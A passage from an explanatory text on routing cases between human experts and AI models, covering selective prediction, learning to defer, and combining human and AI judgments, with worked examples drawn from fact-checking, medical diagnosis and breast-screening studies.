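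Moving the threshold changes both *coverage*, the share of cases the model keeps, and *selective risk*, its average loss on those cases, which is often its error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to balance them. A publisher can set the highest error rate it will tolerate and let the model keep as many sentences as that allows, or it can fix the share the model must keep and minimise the errors.

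*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the first approach to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system kept almost 60 per cent of the images and guaranteed, with 99.9 per cent probability, that its five best guesses would include the right label at least 98 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only for images like those used to set the threshold, and the result does not show whether anyone could do better on the other 40 per cent.

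### Estimating the person's accuracy too

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which takes account of how good the person is at each case. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that have no pigment. Selective prediction would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper also proved that learning to defer and selective prediction have equivalent objectives if the person's loss is the same on every case, as when the person never makes a mistake.

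Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as:

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓ_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | What the model can see of the case |
| *y* | The right answer |
| *h*(*x*) | The model's answer |
| *m* | The person's answer |
| *r*(*x*) | The router's choice: 0 keeps the case with the model, 1 sends it to the person |
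| ℓ | The cost of the model's answer |
| ℓ_exp | The cost of the person's answer, which can include their time |
| 1{…} | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, otherwise 0 |
| E | The average over all cases |

Only one of the two terms counts for each case, because the router sends the case to either the person or the model. If every mistake adds 1 to the loss and the person's time adds nothing, the best router defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer is. If the person's time adds *c*, their probability of being right must exceed that of the model's best answer by at least *c*.

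The person may know things that aren't in the model's input. For example, an editor may remember a phone call with an author. The router doesn't need that information, but it must have learned that editors tend to be right about this author's books.

One way to build the router is to train a model for accuracy, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two estimates for each case. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, and the person is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on both groups may do badly on both. It would be more useful to train the model to do well on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

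They therefore train the model and the router together, by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the system tries to minimise:

−log *p*(right answer) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(hand over)

Here *p* is the probability that the system gives to each option. The first term rewards the system for favouring the right answer, and the second rewards it for favouring the person only on cases that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, of all possible systems, one that minimises the average of this quantity follows the optimal rule.

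Most publishers that pay to use a language model can't retrain it like this, so they would have to estimate the two accuracies separately. This matters less for a large general model than for the simple one in the example. Both methods need examples of the editors' own verdicts, including on easy sentences that nobody would normally ask them to check.

### When people's time is limited

The rule for a single case assumes that an editor is always available. If the editors can't take every sentence that would benefit, the publisher has to choose among them. Suppose it has 100 sentences of each of five kinds, and the editors have time for 200. These error counts are invented:

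| Kind of claim | Model's errors | Editors' errors | Errors avoided by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded conversations | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Disputed borders | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Obsolete units | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Living people | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Sums and conversions | 1 | 20 | −19 |

The model would make 118 errors on its own. If its confidence matches its accuracy, selective prediction sends the editors the conversations and the borders, which leaves 103 errors. Sending them the borders and the living people instead leaves 83 for the same amount of work. This second choice comes from ranking cases by the difference between human and machine error. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) uses this kind of ranking as an ideal benchmark. The benchmark is ideal because it uses the true error rates, which a real router can only estimate.

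Because the editors have limited time, the publisher should also treat each hour as worth more than their hourly pay when deciding which claims to send them. Checking the claims about obsolete units would prevent five errors, but the editors would have to skip a group where they would prevent 15 or 20.

The threshold for sending a case to a person can change from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) account for the delay that each new case causes for the cases behind it in the queue. Their optimal rule defers when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the cost of an expert's review plus the loss from that delay. An editor might therefore get a doubtful sentence on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon. Because they assume that experts are always right, their rule would also send editors unrecorded conversations, where editors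 do no better than the language model.

Some systems set both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people to handle. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), for example, trains its router to send between 55 and 65 per cent of cases to people, so that the model keeps about 40 per cent.

A router can also send a person only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects. A language model assessed all ten, and a selection rule chose which also needed a human assessment. On about 3,400 conference papers, the combination predicted final review scores about as well as full human review did, with 20 to 30 per cent of the human information. Because the target was the score reviewers gave, the study doesn't show whether the combination identifies sound research as well as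 full human review does.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested routing on a task very close to the publisher's. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict was the ground truth.

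The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

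The researchers recruited 475 human raters online without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. On average, the raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority was right 80.6 per cent of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same wave). The AI scored 87.7 per cent.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the AI scored 60.5 per cent and the human majority 71.3. Sending those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent. Rounded counts reproduce the gain:

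| AI's confidence | Sentences | Right if the AI does all | Right with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were 10.8 points better on 14.6 per cent of the sentences, and 0.108 × 0.146 is about 1.6 points.

The accuracy figures don't account for people's time. At the first wave's average of 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each of the 30 extra sentences the system got right. One rating per sentence would take only 11 hours. Individual raters in a second wave were right on 67.3 per cent of these sentences, so single ratings would give about 19 extra correct sentences, at 35 minutes each. Getting the other 11 right would take about four and a half more hours each. Hard sentences probably take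 longer than average to rate, so the true times may be higher. Whether routing is worthwhile, and how many people should rate each sentence, depends on how serious an error would be.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it had handed over, even though it was worse than people at judging them. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations it had picked as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included its reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

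Only search results with evidence produced a significant improvement on the 280 sentences. Separating the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why:

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures.) Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to go along with them, which helped a great deal when the AI was right and did about as much harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40 per cent of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations could still be useful when the AI's conclusion was wrong.

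Routing therefore changes which kind of help is best. If the verdict and reasoning had the same effects on sentences where the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, they would raise people's accuracy by about 13 points. A publisher that tested its display on all its sentences might choose the full explanation, then show it to editors only on the sentences where it misleads them most.

The debate group scored 64.9 per cent, not significantly different from the group without help. The debate had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and the raters may have ignored it. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. All the displays also slowed raters down, which makes deferring cases to them take longer.

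The researchers ran the evidence display again with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

### How far to trust the result

Practice, rather than the evidence, may explain much of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. The researchers opened the final run to people from the earlier experiments, so many of the raters had practised. In a later wave, individual raters without help scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1, and routing with a majority vote reached 90.3 per cent. Adding the evidence raised that to 90.5 per cent, and the researchers found no significant benefit. Showing practised raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. The comparison between waves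 is rough because they had different numbers of ratings per sentence.

The reported gain from routing itself is probably too high as well. The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on the 1,918 sentences, then reported the score on those same sentences. A fairer test would choose the threshold on half the sentences and score it on the other half. A range of thresholds beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with the later wave's ratings, which is reassuring. But that wave used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it tested only whether the result held for new ratings.

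The answer key is another weak point, because people wrote it. Routing got about 30 more sentences right, all among those the AI found hardest, and some of that gain could come from misconceptions that the trained and online raters shared. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, so shared misconceptions are unlikely to explain all of it.

The study is good evidence that people who are worse than the model on average can still improve a system if they take the right cases. It doesn't reliably show how many cases they should take today, because Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and untrained raters might outperform a current model on only a few sentences.

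### When people choose what to hand over

In many workplaces, people decide which cases to send to the model. An editor, for example, has to choose which sentences to paste into a chatbot before seeing how it will handle them. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study this choice mathematically in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. They assume that a person can't distinguish between cases that look the same, and so hands over all of them whenever the machine does better on them on average.

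One of their examples is a grid of 16 equally likely cases. It is easiest to follow as a story about a shopping agent, which they use elsewhere in the paper. The agent has to set the highest price its user should pay. The user knows the kind of purchase but not the state of the market, and the agent knows the market but not the kind of purchase. The right prices are:

| | Market A | Market B | Market C | Market D |
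|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the distance from the right price. For purchase 3, the user knows the answer is 40 and never needs the agent. For the others, the user's best guess is the row's average, 12, which gives an average loss of 272.

The most accurate standalone agent sets the average price for each market. In market D that is 10, although the right price is 0 for every purchase except the third. Users still hand over purchases 1, 2 and 4, because the agent does better on them than they do. But its prices are too high, because its designer also trained it on purchase 3, which nobody gives it. A designer who leaves purchase 3 out gets an agent that sets a price of 0 in market D:

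| Agent | Average loss if it decides everything | Average loss with its user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all purchases | 202 | 54.5 |
| Trained on purchases 1, 2 and 4 | 268 | 5.3 |

The second agent would do worse on a benchmark that covered all the purchases, but its users lose about a tenth as much. A publisher whose editors choose which sentences to give a model should therefore compare models on the kinds of sentence those editors choose.

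A designer could release an agent, see what people use it for, retrain it for those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process may settle on an agent that isn't the best, although it often came close in their simulations. Finding the best agent is computationally hard in general. They also show that a company that wants people to hand over as many categories of cases as possible may build a worse partner than one that aims for the best joint result.

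These results come from a model, not an experiment with users. The model assumes that people know who does better in each category, but real people may keep work because they like control or distrust machines. The argument also applies in reverse, so if software routes cases to editors, the publisher should train the editors on the kinds of sentence they receive.

### Where routing fails

A router can't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. The AI's confidence was above the threshold on the other 125, more than half of its mistakes. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the system would have reached only 93.5 per cent.

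Such mistakes can also go unnoticed indefinitely because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, a system receives the right answer only for the cases it defers. Suppose one in five verdicts at 95 per cent confidence is wrong, but the first few that editors review all happen to be right. The system may then stop deferring verdicts at that level, and the errors would go undetected. The researchers' algorithm guards against this by treating the model as less accurate than its early results suggest until editors have reviewed enough cases. It does not protect against a model that gets worse later, which a publisher could detect only by also checking some of the sentences the model keeps.

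The rule's two estimates are less reliable for unfamiliar cases. If the publisher moves from geography to chemistry, the model may no longer be well calibrated, and the publisher has no records of how well its editors judge chemistry. The threshold that worked for the geography books is then little more than a guess, so people should check a larger share of sentences until the publisher has tested both the model and the editors on chemistry.

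Routing helps little if people and the model find the same cases hard. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters scored 71.3 per cent on the low-confidence sentences that the AI got right and 61.5 per cent on those it got wrong. They still did well enough to help, but if they had averaged 60 per cent across the 280 sentences, routing would have taken many hours and made the system slightly worse.

People's reliability can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If a model correctly cleared 77 per cent, a router designed to avoid false alarms should send cases to the radiologists early and to the model later. Mou and colleagues built a router that tracks whether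 a person's recent answers were right, and it beat the standard method in simulations. A real system would need quick feedback on whether each answer was right, and in medicine that feedback can take months.

The router can make people less accurate by sending them a very different mix of cases from the one they expect. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, in which about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the collapsed lungs.

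Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People were right about 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when the two kinds were equally common, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were smooth. After a long run of identical answers, they seemed to doubt themselves and switch to the wrong one. They were not experts, and nobody told them what mix to expect or whether their answers were right, so the effect may be smaller among professionals. But the rule for a single case assumes that sending one case to a person doesn't affect how well they judge the others, and these results contradict that. The researchers suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, which a publisher could easily do, though they didn't test whether it works.

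## Combining human and AI judgments on the same case

Routing sends each sentence to either an editor or the model. A publisher could also have both judge the same sentence and combine their answers. Usually this means *advice-taking*, in which the editor sees the model's answer and then decides. In *pooling*, the editor and the model answer without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines them. Most of the evidence concerns advice-taking.

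### The average effect of AI advice

The earlier claim that augmentation without synergy is common is based on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

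The experiments scored performance in different units, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Augmentation compares the human-AI pair with the person alone, while synergy compares it with whichever of the two did better alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If editors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 for synergy means the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two did alone.

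Synergy averaged −0.23 and augmentation averaged 0.64. Synergy was +0.46 where people were better alone, so adding the AI helped, but −0.54 where the AI was better alone, so adding the person made the results worse.

One set of experiments shows both results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) used the same design for several tasks, including naming birds in photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues give these accuracies:

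| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, and its advice helped people more with the reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points). But the birds were the only task where people with advice were more accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it fits the reviews, where people alone did little better than chance. Someone that inaccurate will usually be wrong when they overrule an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time.

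### The update for generative AI

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. The October 2026 run includes 420 papers and 1,955 effects, and augmentation was 0.53. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those synergy was −0.35. Better AI has therefore not eliminated the problem. It may have made it worse, since the first meta-analysis found losses when the AI alone outperformed people alone. However, the two synergy figures come from different tasks and their margins of error overlap.

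Results were better for both augmentation and synergy when people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had suggested the same, but only three of its experiments assigned separate parts in advance.

Neither average is a good forecast for a particular workplace, because results varied greatly between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, about 85 per cent of the effects came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Synergy was +0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but with so few results this could have been chance. Both synergy figures leave out work that a person or an AI can't do alone. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely than the lower one to have benefited from luck.

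The update has further weaknesses. Its synergy figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight that fit the overall pattern worst. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company agreed with 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions. The finding about divided labour is exploratory, because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons.

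A different objection is that the participants had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. In the typical study, people did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, synergy was −0.31. When they got both, it was +0.30, though that figure rests on 24 effects and its margin of error includes zero. No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain the change in synergy.

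### From a person's accuracy curve to a policy

An organisation could avoid the losses by using people only where they improve on the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a method for finding those cases from a single curve. The method, described here from the August 2026 version, applies to yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true.

Suppose the AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. If *x* is 0.24, the AI's best answer is "false", and it will be right 76 per cent of the time. In general, the AI alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the greater of the two numbers. Now show *x* to a person, let them investigate, and record how often they are right. Their accuracy at each value of *x* is a curve, V(*x*). The rule is then:

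let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > V(*x*); otherwise let the person decide

Four points from the experiment's first stage show how this works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the number is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

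Anyone can match the AI's accuracy by copying its answers. If V(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy, people must be changing right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never be less accurate than the AI, so saving time would be the only reason to automate.

The curve also determines whether people should see the exact probability for each case or only an average for a group of cases. Suppose half the statements are at 0.24 and half are at 0.81. People who saw each statement's own number would be right about 76 per cent of the time, the average of 73 and 79. If they saw only the average, 0.525, they would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Because the measured curve is *convex*, meaning that it dips in the middle, showing the exact number is best for every case that goes to a person. In other settings, a confident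 number might make people so careless that hiding it would be better, and the curve would then have a different shape.

This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see, not on which cases the AI has kept or how the designer chose the number. If this holds, one experiment is enough to predict the results of untested policies. The assumption can fail if the person and the AI know the same things, because the person then adds little on cases where the AI is unsure.

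### Testing the policies

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 per cent of which were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned a bonus for each correct answer and were told after each statement whether it was true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as if they had copied GPT-4o (73.3 per cent).

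The totals are similar, but the differences within them are large. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that band. The best policy was therefore to give people the statements inside the band, show them the probability, and let the AI decide the rest.

In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. Full automation is included for comparison:

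| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
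| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual results. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also a little easier for people.

People who saw the exact probability for every statement did 3.4 points better than people who didn't, but a point worse than the AI alone. The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, because showing people the probability for their share added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance.

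The division also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds, when they judged everything with the AI's help, to 20 seconds under the best policy, counting the statements the AI handled. Even so, people spent about 33 minutes per 100 statements to get 1.6 more of them right, or about 21 minutes per extra correct answer. As with DeepMind's routing, whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

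### Why people gave the AI too little weight

In the fact-checking experiment, participants changed too many of the AI's answers mainly because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true, and 16 per cent of those they called definitely true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each bias affected accuracy by comparing people's conclusions with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own findings would have accounted for 1.7 of those points, and correcting their distrust of the AI for only 0.1. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they assumed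 that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

The result may not apply to professionals. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave AI too little weight because they distrusted it, and found no sign of overconfidence. A publisher whose editors overrule the model too often would therefore have to find out whether they distrust the model or overrate their own judgment. Evidence of the model's accuracy might persuade editors who distrust it, but overconfident editors need to see their own error rates.

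The experiment also gives reason not to expect too much from feedback alone. Its participants learned the right answer after every statement and still lost accuracy by overruling a confident AI. This doesn't refute Berger and colleagues, since thirty statements may be too few to learn from and GPT-4o gave participants no explanations to check.

### What a better model does to the division

GPT-4o is now an old model. Since V(*x*) describes people, the researchers could keep the curve and replace the AI's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. These are their predictions for 5,000 statements:

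| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division | Share that goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People still judge about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (calculated before rounding). With GPT-4o, people had to judge about 20 statements for each extra correct answer. With Sol they would have to judge about 35, because most of the statements they receive are near the edge of the band, where they are barely more accurate than the AI.

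The second column of figures is relevant to any plan to have people review everything. If people made the final decisions after seeing Sol's probability, those decisions would be 3.4 points less accurate than Sol's own.

Nobody has tested people working with Sol, so even the estimated gain of 0.4 points may be too high. In 2024, participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which gave them information it lacked. Sol can read the same pages. When its confidence is still low after searching, a person with a search engine may also fail to find the answer, and would then do worse than the 2024 curve predicts.

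The answer key makes Sol look less accurate than it is. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the key's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If those 20 are typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5 per cent than to 14. Some of the apparent gain from human judgment could then come from people agreeing with faulty answers in the key.

### Pooling judgments that people make independently

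When people take advice from an AI, they have to decide how much weight to give it, which the fact-checkers did badly. In pooling, a formula sets the weight. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development tested pooling on medical diagnosis in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers had 40,762 diagnoses by doctors, covering 2,133 written descriptions of patients. The doctors had worked alone, without seeing an AI's answer. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five AI models and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses. A diagnosis earned points from every list that included it: one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases.

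In an invented example, a doctor with a weight of 1 and a model with a weight of 1.2 disagree about a breathless patient:

| Diagnosis | Doctor's list | Model's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | First: 1 | Second: 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Heart failure | Not listed | First: 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | Second: 0.5 | Not listed | 0.5 |

The embolism wins, although the more accurate source preferred heart failure.

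Adding one doctor improved the accuracy of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. Adding more doctors improved it further. Such synergy is rare when people take advice from an AI that is better than they are.

Combining diagnoses from doctors and models worked because the two made different mistakes. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, most often in first place. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so when a doctor and a model are both wrong, they rarely choose the same one, while their correct answers match and add up. Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model were.

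The publisher would benefit less from this scattering because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. When an editor and a model are both wrong, they always agree, and no formula can detect the error.

The study simulated groups by combining existing answers, so it doesn't show what doctors would do with a pooled diagnosis. The models also date from around 2024, and a current model would make fewer mistakes for doctors to correct. The case descriptions probably under-represent very simple and very rare cases. Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

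### How much different mistakes are worth

More recently, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people and AI models made different mistakes, but they found no way to use those differences to make better decisions. They collected judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI was lying or whether a plan was unsafe. Majority votes by three people recruited online were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones, people and models scored 0.41 and two models from different companies scored 0.60, so a person was a more useful second opinion than another model.

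Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have scored 78 per cent. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, even the rule that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues had found a similarly small effect with GPT-5-mini, where combining the answers added 0.4 points.

Combining the judgments probably could never have reached 78 per cent. On a question with two options, someone who tosses a coin will be right on about half of a model's mistakes, but nobody can use this because there is no way to tell which tosses are right. Some of the apparent room for improvement in any such study comes from this kind of luck. The doctors had knowledge that the models lacked, which is probably one reason pooling worked for them.

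AI advice can also remove the differences that make a second opinion useful. When people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Their accuracy rose on the items it got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, which hid the loss. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a controlled comparison, and on some items the version of Sonnet that advised people lacked the web search that the tested version had. But the pattern matches the DeepMind study, in which raters who saw the AI's verdict tended to accept it even when it was wrong.

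### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees

Pooling several human opinions on every case takes a lot of effort. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a method that takes less. One person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Across six real datasets, including medical diagnoses and deepfakes, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments.

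A vote among people is an easy standard to beat if the AI is better than they are. The publisher would want to know whether the method beats the model alone. Take the editor from the first section, who gets 90 sentences in 100 right, and the model, which gets 94. How often they disagree depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| Out of 100 sentences | If their mistakes are unrelated | If they share most mistakes |
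|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6 | 88 |
| Only the model right | 9.4 | 6 |
| Only the editor right | 5.4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 0.6 | 4 |

The second editor improves on the model only if they are right about the disputed sentences more often than the model is, which means more than 64 per cent of the time if the mistakes are unrelated and more than 75 per cent if they are mostly shared. A second editor who was right on 90 per cent of the disputes would bring overall accuracy to 97.9 or 95.2 per cent, respectively. As with deferral, the disputed sentences are likely to be the hard ones, so the publisher should test the second editor on them separately.

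### Reviewing the answers of a better model

Many organisations have a person review the model's answer and make the final decision. If the model is better at the task, the reviewer will usually be wrong when they disagree with it. In the table above, the editor is right in 36 per cent of disagreements if the mistakes are unrelated, and in 25 per cent if they are mostly shared. An editor who overrules the model every time they disagree lowers the system's accuracy to their own 90 per cent.

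The reviewer therefore needs a reason beyond disagreement to change the model's answer. A page that contradicts the answer is a good reason, and so is information the model couldn't have had, such as what an author said on the phone. The publisher could require editors to record their reason for each change, then check which kinds of reason usually lead to correct changes.

Asking for the editor's verdict before showing the model's also makes sense. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, because an editor working alone can catch a mistake that they would have accepted after reading the model's answer. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's probability on the uncertain statements barely worsened the results. But the editor has to do the whole job each time, so this is practical only for sentences where the model's confidence is low or a mistake would have serious consequences.

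A less accurate reviewer can still be useful if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose again that printing a falsehood is as bad as ten wasted lookups. A sentence that the model calls true is then worth looking up if the chance that it is false is more than one in 11, or about 9 per cent. If half the sentences are false and the editor's and model's mistakes are unrelated, that chance is 36 per cent when the editor objects, so the publisher should look the sentence up. But the publisher should not let the editor clear a sentence that the model has flagged.

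The chance that the editor's objection is right depends heavily on how many sentences are false. If only one in ten is false, and both parties are as accurate on false sentences as on true ones, that chance drops to 6 per cent, and the lookup is no longer worth doing.

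## Testing an allocation in use and revising it

A test like the publisher's shows whether people or the model make fewer mistakes on a sample of cases, but not what happens once editors know the model is involved, new kinds of sentence arrive or the software breaks. A cautious organisation therefore introduces a new division of work in stages. It tests the model on past cases, runs it alongside people without showing them its output, conducts a randomised trial, releases the system in a limited form, and keeps auditing it afterwards.

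Breast screening provides good evidence on most of these stages. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and a further review settles disagreements. If the image looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening, so the readers may have missed it.

### Replaying past cases

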